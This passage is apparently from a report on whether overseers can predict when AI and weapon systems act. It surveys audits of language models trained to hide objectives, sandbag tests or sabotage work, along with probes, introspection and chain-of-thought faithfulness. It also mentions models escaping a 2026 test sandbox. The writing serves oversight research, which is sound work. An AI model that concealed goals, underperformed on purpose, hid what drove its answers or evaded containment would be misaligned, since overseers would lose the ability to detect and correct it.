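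In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such changes in language models. An AI investigator looks through a model's answers for something unexpected, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and reruns the model after each edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range also caused the error, so the investigator had found a condition that applied to more than one prompt.

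An investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars, so running thousands is practical. But each one starts from behavior that has already appeared, and for a weapon the first example might be a shootdown. The investigator also tests only the edits it comes up with.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that developers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Developers have to choose the property in advance and find labeled examples of it. Each reading covers one moment, and a positive reading doesn't show what in the input caused it. A probe might warn that a system is about to act, but it would not list the situations in which the system will act.

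Other tools don't require anyone to choose a property first. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a copy of the model to describe the activations in words. A second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and training rewards descriptions that make this possible.

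Anthropic used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, as though the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. Descriptions from a few conversations thus led the researchers to look for, and find, the source of the general pattern. In some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. But the descriptions contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for recurring themes and checking the conclusions by other means.

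It is unclear how much the tools add to careful reading of the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the language descriptions had suggested a cause, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from an account of the behavior alone. In a larger test, they had an AI predictor read a conversation and judge whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Access to sparse autoencoders, language descriptions or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) did not improve its judgments. The result was the same when they used a model from another company as the predictor.

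The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The language descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behavior. This finding is more credible because several of the people who ran the test had helped develop the tools. The researchers excluded methods that alter the activations to see what happens, because altering them comes close to running the experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a method on a poem. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and fed the difference back into the model, and the rhyme changed about half the time.

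### Blind audits

Researchers can also test a whole investigation by planting a behavior in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known early study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The training documents included an invented Oxford study of 52 such errors, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

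According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier success on this task depended heavily on access to the training data, where an auditor who searches for "reward model" can find the fake study. Developers have that access, but a regulator or a customer may not. In the 2026 work, AI auditors given descriptions of the model's activations in words could find the objective without the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

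Two later audits, each of five models, had opposite results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, asked auditors to find models that deliberately did badly on tests. Two of the five did, and the team that trained them was trying to defeat the auditors. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. They classified only one model correctly, because they found one of the two underperforming models but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Coin tosses would average 2.5 correct, but would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result does not show that the methods were worse than guessing.

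In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, and two were harmless. An AI agent had produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the auditor read those with the most worrying scores. The agent's own summary and average scores identified only one saboteur, because clear evidence in single conversations was hard to spot among thousands of others.

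The main difference is probably concealment. Anthropic's saboteur models were not trained to hide what they did, and some wrote openly that they intended sabotage. An audit that catches such a model is useful, but its success is weak evidence that it would also catch a model that behaves well whenever an auditor might be watching.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models, each given one of 14 planted behaviors and trained not to confess it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, which requires no access to the target's internals. Tools that read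 or altered the target's activations helped on some models and made the investigator less successful on others. Every model had a planted behavior, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

One planted behavior shows how hard a condition can be to find. The model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. An investigator using ordinary chat rarely discovered this because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher, and none of the internal tools helped. When a different tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed up on this and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

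### Planted behavior and natural behavior

These success rates depend on how researchers planted the behavior. Averaged across all the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. The easiest group had learned from documents describing the behavior, while the hardest had learned from examples of it and was then trained not to confess, using a more effective method.

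Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it at similar rates. The habit was still much easier to find with internal tools in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training than when they had added it in a separate step at the end. The first method is closer to how an unplanned habit would arise.

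Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that narrow training on a planted behavior tends to leave the concept active in the model even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural behavior usually depends on something in the prompt, like the parameter names in the coding error, so nothing looks out of place. Success rates on planted behavior therefore probably overstate how often auditors would succeed on natural behavior.

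Auditors may also do best when a model states what they are looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical settings. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often auditors without access to its internals found it (correlation 0.79).

Theoretical work has shown that someone can hide a trigger in some kinds of model so well that no practical inspection would find it.

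### Can a model report its own conditions?

If a model could describe its conditions accurately, much of this work would be unnecessary. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that language models can describe some behaviors they learned in training, such as a preference for short-sighted choices, without seeing examples in the prompt, but had more difficulty describing what triggers a behavior. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) explains that after learning that a trigger leads to a behavior, a model often can't work backward from the behavior to the trigger.

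Shen and colleagues tested this on two models with seven or eight billion weights, each with a planted trigger. They asked each model to name its trigger and scored its best guess from 0 to 1 by overlap with the actual trigger. After ordinary training, both scored 0. Extra training on reversed examples, which had worked on larger models in the earlier study, raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.04, even with 200 guesses. The models did much better after a further stage in which they proposed triggers and received rewards for those that worked. But that stage was partly a search, because it required running the model with each proposed trigger and knowing what kind of misbehavior to look for.

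In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They prepared hundreds of versions of one model with known behaviors, trained the add-on to produce the right description for each, and applied it to models not used in its training. On AuditBench, an investigator with the add-on succeeded in 59% of runs. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench's own figure for its best tool is 58%, so the advantage may be small.

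The add-on was better at revealing what a model did than when or why. Nine of the test models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. The add-on's reports led to the discovery of this behavior at least once in seven of them, but never mentioned the code, which was the trigger. In a copy of the reward-exploiting model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with two without it, but it did not reveal the objective that connected them.

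False reports are another problem. The add-on reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from the two underperforming models in the British audit, and in 15.8% of responses from models with other planted behaviors. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, a single report would raise the probability that a particular model was doing so from 10% to only about 19%. Many responses from the same model would be better evidence if auditors knew how often a harmless model of that type produces such reports.

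A more exact test is whether a model can identify which changes to an input would reverse its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran all 1,920 combinations to find exactly where each model's prediction switched. They then asked the models to change a person's details so that the prediction would reverse, and on average 97% of the changes worked. When they asked for the smallest such change, only 36% worked, because the models usually changed too little.

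The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a large enough change almost always reverses a prediction. When asked a similar question about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house in the data, which reveals very little about where the prediction changes. In a check on one model, 91.4% of the changes that had failed still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable predictions do not explain the failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

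Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. They can test this by training two models on the same record of the first model's behavior. If the first then predicts itself better than the second does, it must be using something not in the record. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports such an advantage. Karvonen and colleagues found none when they ran the comparison on two small models and a much wider range of natural behavior. Training did make models better at predicting themselves, but only about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 was at predicting them from the same conversation. If that holds more generally, an overseer could learn as much from a good outside observer as from asking the system.

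### Does stated reasoning show what drove an answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer can read this reasoning without special tools, but it may not show the real reason for a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines reasoning as faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. Models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but their reasoning is still sometimes unfaithful.

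The usual test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer B, and compares the result with the same question without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint must have influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the model acknowledges this. Karvonen and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to explain its answers after the fact, and it judged the hint's role correctly 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same text, was correct 64% of the time. After training on explanations of its own behavior, the Qwen model reached 68%. Success with hints may not carry over to other influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

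Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. An overseer who read only the model's output would have had no clue that the reward had caused the change. The effect depended on the size of the reward, however, and disappeared in the public version of the model.

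Because of such omissions, some researchers measure monitorability separately from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) explains that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a factor that mattered. An overseer might find nothing wrong with any stated step and still be unable to predict what the model will do when the unstated factor changes.

Asking a model to explain itself can be worthwhile even if the explanation is unreliable. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to explain their secret rules truthfully and others to give a false rule. Truthful explanations raised the investigator's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, and false ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%. Based on those figures, an investigator who could not tell them apart would still gain on average if more than about 18% of explanations were truthful. The false explanations did little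 damage partly because the investigator could also compare them with ten real decisions. An overseer would have no such decisions for a condition that has never occurred, so a false explanation could do much more harm.

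## Can people learn to predict what a learned system will do?

An organization may know what makes a system act, but the system's overseers may not be able to use that knowledge. It may never reach them, as happened with Patriot crews before 2003. If it does, they still have to apply it to a new case in the time they have. The small aircraft classifier described earlier adds up points for each track. An engineer could give an operator those points, or could say that a silent aircraft counts as a threat if it is fast or descending. Both descriptions predict the same labels, but an operator with ten seconds will find the second much easier to use.

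Nobody can say with confidence what will trigger a large network to act. Overseers have to use examples, explanations and experience to form their own idea of how the system behaves, which psychologists call a mental model.

### How researchers measure prediction

Researchers show people some of a system's past decisions, sometimes with explanations, and then ask them to predict what it will decide in a new case, even if they think that decision would be wrong. For an agent that acts over time, researchers can ask people to predict several moves. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched three runs of a scripted agent in a simple grid world, saw the start of another run and predicted the next five steps.

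A high score for predicting a system's output can be misleading when the system gives the same output most of the time. If a system labels 95 of every 100 tracks friendly, someone who always predicts "friendly" will be right 95% of the time but will miss every track the system labels hostile. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing people on equal numbers of tracks the system labels friendly and hostile, or by comparing people's predictions with and without the information being tested.

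### Which rules can people work out?

People can predict what some very complicated software will do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts sorted by one of 25 hidden rules. Participants practiced predicting which of two posts the rule would rank higher and learned after each answer whether they were right. They then made the same kind of prediction about new posts, without feedback.

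People predicted correctly 85% of the time when the software's rule used a concept that they readily think of, could treat as a single idea, and would apply much as the software did. When a rule failed at least one of these conditions, accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. The amount of computation behind the rule mattered little. People could predict a ranking of posts by toxicity, which a neural network scored, but did little better than chance when the software ranked posts by their share of commas.

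Participants mainly struggled to find the rule, since those who described it exactly then predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly. In the conditions that met all three criteria, 61% of participants described the rule exactly or nearly so, compared with less than 1% in the others. Practice with feedback was evidently not enough for people to find an unfamiliar rule, at least in a session of about 20 minutes. However, the 54% figure is partly a result of the design, because Popowski and colleagues had added unpredictable random noise to some of the rules.

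About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a largely mistaken idea of the rule. For example, posts with many likes also tend to have many retweets, so someone who thought the rule depended on one when it depended on the other could still score well. An overseer who made this kind of mistake would have a good record until the two features stopped occurring together.

A network trained to recognize threats probably meets the three conditions only in part. "Threat" is a familiar idea, but if the network has learned to associate desert dust with threats, what it classifies as a threat will differ from what the operator means by the word, in a way the operator has no reason to suspect.

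### Errors that people can anticipate

Overseers don't need to predict everything a system does if they can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people worked better with a system whose errors were simple to describe and consistent, meaning that it always failed in the situations described. A classifier that mislabels every silent aircraft below 5,000 feet has both properties. One that mislabels a tenth of all silent aircraft at random might make fewer errors, but an operator could not tell which labels to doubt.

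*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a study from a Pentagon research program on explainable AI, shows what people can do once they know such a pattern. Researchers planted faults in software that fought battles in a computer game. One fault made the software stop attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could switch the software off at the right moments, or use their own units to draw the enemy out of that corner so that the software kept working. Moving a return route away from a Patriot battery's weak spot would be a similar solution.

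The study suggests that people may sometimes do better with a simpler, more consistent system than with a more capable one. This depends on their having enough time to learn the simpler system's faults and act on them. Otherwise, they will probably do better with whichever system makes fewer errors.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

Retraining can make a system more accurate while making its users worse at predicting when it will fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes a user's mental model as a set of beliefs about which inputs to trust the system with. If an update changes where the system fails, those beliefs become outdated, and the user may not know.

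An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 tracks, 200 of them over water. The old software mislabels half of those 200 and makes no other errors. The operator knows this, so they check every track over water by other means, correct every wrong label and trust the software on the rest. They keep doing so after an update.

| Software | Errors over water | Errors over land | Errors that remain after the operator's checks |
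|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Most accurate update | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Compatible update | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The most accurate update halves the software's errors, but the operator now lets 50 of them through instead of none. The last row shows the remedy that Bansal and colleagues proposed in a companion paper. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that developers retrain the system with an extra penalty for mistakes the old version did not make. They usually lose some accuracy by doing so.

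Developers could instead install the most accurate version and tell the operator where it now fails, but with a large network they may not know. The penalty can be applied without that knowledge, but it requires test cases that include the situations where new errors would appear. It is worth the lost accuracy only if users had learned the old errors, which Patriot crews mostly had not.

### Do explanations help people predict?

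Language models can explain their answers, and a good explanation should let people predict how the model will answer related questions. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, it should also answer that penguins can fly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 let people make such predictions. In one case, GPT-4 said that it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

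When a model's explanation implied an answer to a new yes-or-no question, the model gave that answer about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well it predicted the model's answers. Training models to write explanations that people like would therefore be a poor way to make the models predictable.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted without the explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few participants. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may have come from seeing the task a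 second time. Still, supervisors are less likely to check a system's behavior if they become much more confident in their predictions, even if those predictions are not much more accurate.

The participants' notes suggest why explanations helped only in some cases. People predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that also settled the new question, and poorly when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than a coin toss. Some participants gave up a correct prediction because a persuasive detail in the explanation suggested the wrong answer.

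There is better news about newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. The predictor saw the model's answer to one case and guessed its answer to the other. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. To compare models fairly, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

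(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the error.

But the predictors were five other AI models, so the results show that the explanations contain useful information, not that a person could extract it. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped AI judges far more than they helped people. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on which model gave them, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight. Its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

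A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than explanations from another model that gave the same answer. This suggests that models have some self-knowledge, which Karvonen and colleagues did not find when they compared two small models.

Some of the remaining error cannot be removed because the models' answers are partly random. For one model, Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would remove only 78% of the error. Explanations can also change from one run to the next (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026), so an overseer may get a different reason the next time.

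### What people conclude from a system's successes

Most users never study explanations. They watch a system succeed at something and assume it can do similar things. This inference works fairly well with people, because someone who can do college physics can nearly always do elementary arithmetic.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then to revise the estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. They collected 18,972 examples. Llama 2's performance often did not match the revised estimates. For instance, it correctly tracked players who traded positions in a soccer match in one question but failed on another with very similar wording.

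A more capable model can be worse to rely on. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem, trusts it with all mathematics, and gets wrong answers that the user of the weaker model would have avoided.

Vafa and colleagues found signs of this when they compared eight models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a wrong answer was no worse than a missed chance to use the model, and worst when mistakes were so harmful that people should rely on a model only if they were 99% sure it was right. The differences in the second case were tiny, with all eight scores between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human estimates for this comparison came from a statistical model. All eight models are now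 old. Newer ones fail less often, but results on the Google benchmark described earlier show that they too may answer three versions of a question correctly and fail the fourth.

Evidence about agents is thinner. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used an AI agent tried several on simple tasks. Some thought they had to break a task into steps and assign them one at a time. One participant expected to supply the material for a slide presentation, but the agent did the research itself. These users underestimated the agents, which can be harmful if an agent does more than its user meant to allow. Only 9 to 13 people tried each combination of agent and task, and the researchers did not ask for predictions that they could score.

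People cannot learn to predict what will trigger a learned system from experience alone. Anthropic's researchers had the full transcripts of the 2026 break-ins and knew the models far better than any user, but their first explanation of what had triggered the attacks was wrong for one of the models.

### An aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 people

Supervisors who cannot predict when a system will be wrong may still catch an error by judging the case themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft in partly hidden images.

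In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was described as "still undergoing testing" or as having completed extensive testing, and whether the advice was right.

The main result was that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%. The chance was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

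These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance on AI in general more than automation bias. The participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, about the rate expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

### Do trained people do better?

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the image. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

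The cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the two rates for civilians were nearly the same. A commander would want this, since the cadets used information about the system's reliability instead of trusting or distrusting AI in general.

Training may not have caused the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, more of them had studied science or engineering, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, when chatbots had already become common. They were also better at recognizing the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice, although the adjustment should account for some of that.

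The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may overstate their distrust. The number of trials is about what the design would produce if the researchers had included those where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as rejecting good advice. If so, the true rate of distrust is much lower, and the similar rates are only weak evidence that training fails to reduce excessive distrust.

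### From the laboratory to a crew with seconds to decide

The time limits in these experiments are realistic. Seven to ten seconds is close to the shorter estimate of how long the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado. Most of the other differences suggest that real crews would find it harder to resist wrong advice:

- **Their own judgment.** Participants looked at the aircraft and answered before they received any advice. A Patriot crew sees the software's label first and may have no image to compare it with.
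- **Checking.** The cadet comparison left out the harder rounds, in which one of the aircraft's features was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice. Those rounds are the closest to a missile symbol on a radar screen.
- **Reliability.** The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. A real system is usually right, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the cadet study, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation.
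- **Consequences.** Participants lost little by rejecting correct advice. A crew that rejects a correct missile warning may die.

Real crews have some advantages over the people in these studies, since they train for much longer, work in teams and can sometimes ask another unit. But none of these studies tested people after hours of uneventful watching, or measured whether they noticed a danger when the system gave no warning.

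The evidence on displays is indirect but fairly consistent with the studies of explanations. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, the most effective designs encourage people to check the system's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Showing an air-defense crew a target's speed and climb next to its label would probably help more than a sentence explaining why the software chose that label. If the sensors were working, the crew could compare the measurements with how a missile flies.

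Feedback on past decisions helps people learn which errors a system often makes, but a crew will seldom see a rare one. Suppose that a system mislabels one friendly aircraft in 50,000, always under the same conditions, and that a crew watches 50 friendly aircraft a day for 100 days. The crew has only about a 10% chance of seeing the error. A hundred such crews would together see it about ten times, so if they reported every wrong label to one place, analysts could look for the pattern and trainers could put it into exercises. Crews would then learn to recognize a few dangerous situations that others had already found, which is much easier than working out the system's behavior themselves. They would still be unprepared for any situation that nobody had reported.

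## What can be required when the conditions are not fully known?

The owner of the floodlight described earlier may never find out everything that sets it off. If it keeps waking the neighbors, the owner can fit a timer that cuts the power at midnight. The owner then doesn't need to know what would trigger the light after midnight, but it won't come on for a burglar either. Overseers can similarly limit where, when and on what an autonomous system may act. They then need to know less about its trigger conditions, but they usually lose some useful actions along with the harmful ones.

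### Restrictions on Patriot after 2003

The U.S. Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, chose the bluntest restriction. Hawley reports that after the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless it specifically approved the shot. This could protect friendly aircraft even if nobody understood Patriot's classification rules, as long as the approving officer had better information than the battery's own screen provided.

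The drawback of this restriction was delay. In the earlier example of a threatened airfield, the crew has 15 seconds to launch, so if a request for approval takes 20 seconds, the battery can't defend the airfield. Hawley writes that the time available against ballistic missiles is often too short for such requests, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction seems to have done little harm, but the Air Force could not have known that in advance. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

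Safe return corridors take less time. The Defense Science Board recommended them because about 60 Patriot fire units and 41,000 coalition flights could have produced millions of encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. A corridor reduces the number of encounters, and engineers need to know only how the software classifies one set of speeds, heights and turns. They can find out by flying an aircraft along the route with its transponder off while a battery tracks it with its launchers disabled. But a damaged aircraft or one short of fuel may be unable to follow the corridor, and an enemy who learns the route can use it too.

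The British complaint about broad missile criteria suggests another remedy, narrowing the criteria to missiles the enemy is known to have. The table uses invented numbers to show the benefits and drawbacks of this over a campaign of 41,000 sorties.

| | Broad criteria | Narrow criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missiles recognized | 99% | 80% |
| Friendly flights mislabeled | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
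| Friendly aircraft mislabeled in the campaign | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Missiles missed if the enemy fires 5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Missiles missed if the enemy fires 50 | 0.5 | 10 |

If every mistake does equal harm, the narrow criteria are better until the enemy fires about 20 missiles. Choosing the criteria therefore requires good intelligence about the enemy as well as knowledge of the software. In 2003, the only track that U.S. batteries engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, so narrow criteria would probably have done no harm.

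The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control over major actions. Unlike the other measures, this one doesn't reduce what people need to know, because an operator who has to approve a shot needs grounds for refusing it. Hawley says air-defense systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Officials considered the requirement met even when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

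### Where and when a learned system may operate

Developers of driverless cars define an operating domain, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. A commander can do the same for a weapon by specifying an area, a time period and a type of target.

A narrow domain makes testing much more informative. If the domain fixes 12 of the 20 yes-or-no factors discussed earlier, for example by ruling out rain, darkness and jamming, only 256 combinations remain, and 61,500 trials are enough to test each one about 240 times. This assumes that the testers thought of the factors that matter and that the system stays inside its domain.

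A person can check the date, the map and the weather forecast before switching the system on. Other conditions change while it is running, and the software itself may have to recognize that it has reached the edge of the domain. That recognition may depend on another learned condition. For example, a ban on driving in closed construction zones won't keep a car out of one it fails to recognize.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear under Pentagon policy whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Limiting the attack to "that formation" is now hard for software to apply. The drones can still follow a limit such as "within this square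 on the map, until noon" because they need only their position and a clock, but the square may also contain vehicles that the brigade never meant to attack.

### Fixed limits on actions

Developers can also put a written rule between the learned part of a system and whatever carries out its decisions. The learned part proposes an action, and the rule blocks it if it falls outside set bounds.

Cruise's robotaxi might have stayed still in 2023 under a rule that locked the car in place after any impact until remote staff released it. The software's mistake about the direction of the impact would then not have mattered. But a car that someone had lightly bumped on a railroad crossing would also have to wait there.

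Software agents are usually limited by restricting their access. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests, a working block on outside connections would have contained Anthropic's models regardless of what the models believed. The testers thought they had such a block, and they could have checked by trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment. This check takes a minute and requires no understanding of the model.

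Another kind of limit caps the number of times a system can act. If a battery may launch two interceptors before a person has to renew its permission, a fault that affects every track can't lead to ten launches on its own. The cap doesn't prevent the first mistake, and in a heavy attack it could leave the battery waiting for permission while missiles arrive. A limit can also fail because someone lifts it without realizing what it was preventing, as the Patriot tactical director did by ordering the launchers to ready.

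### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

Learned systems tend to be least reliable on inputs unlike those in their training data, so developers add software that measures how unusual each new input is. With two measurements, such as speed and altitude, a common formula is

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

where x and y are the distances of the two measurements from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them in the training data. Suppose that faster aircraft usually fly higher, with r = 0.9. A track two standard deviations above average in both speed and altitude has d = 2.1, which is not very unusual. A track equally far above average in speed but equally far below average in altitude has d = 8.9. Neither of its measurements is extreme, but hardly any training example combined them, so the software should warn the operator.

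Such warnings can be a burden. If developers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary flights exceed it, a campaign of 41,000 sorties in 30 days would produce about 14 false warnings a day. Crews might start to ignore them, but a higher threshold would miss more of the inputs that matter.

The system can also be wrong about an input that looks familiar. If a classifier has learned to associate desert dust with threats, as in the earlier example, a fast friendly jet over the desert would closely resemble the threats in its training data, and a check for unfamiliar inputs might not flag it.

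### Warnings about failed sensors

An equipment check can send a known signal through a sensor and compare the output with the correct result. If the Gettysburg had automatically queried one of its own jets every few minutes and displayed how many replies it received, the new watch might have noticed that the ship's IFF was failing.

Engineers also have to decide what the system does after a warning. A car can usually slow down and stop. If the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was unavailable, Patriot's 1987 software skipped the final IFF query and proceeded to launch. Holding fire would have been safer for friendly aircraft, but an enemy could then have kept the battery from firing by jamming its IFF. No default is safe in every situation, so commanders need to know their system's default and choose one that suits the threat.

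### New tests after an update

Repeating tens of thousands of clean trials after every update is seldom practical, but developers can limit the harm by updating part of a fleet first. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes one dangerous event per 5,000 car-days of driving. If a company with 3,067 cars, as Waymo had in 2025, updates them all, it can expect about 18 such events in the first 30 days. If it updates only 300 cars, it can expect about two, with an 83% chance of at least one event that could reveal the fault. Staged updates work well for cars that drive every day, but much less well for a weapon that may go years without encountering an enemy.

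### When the limit and the system share a fault

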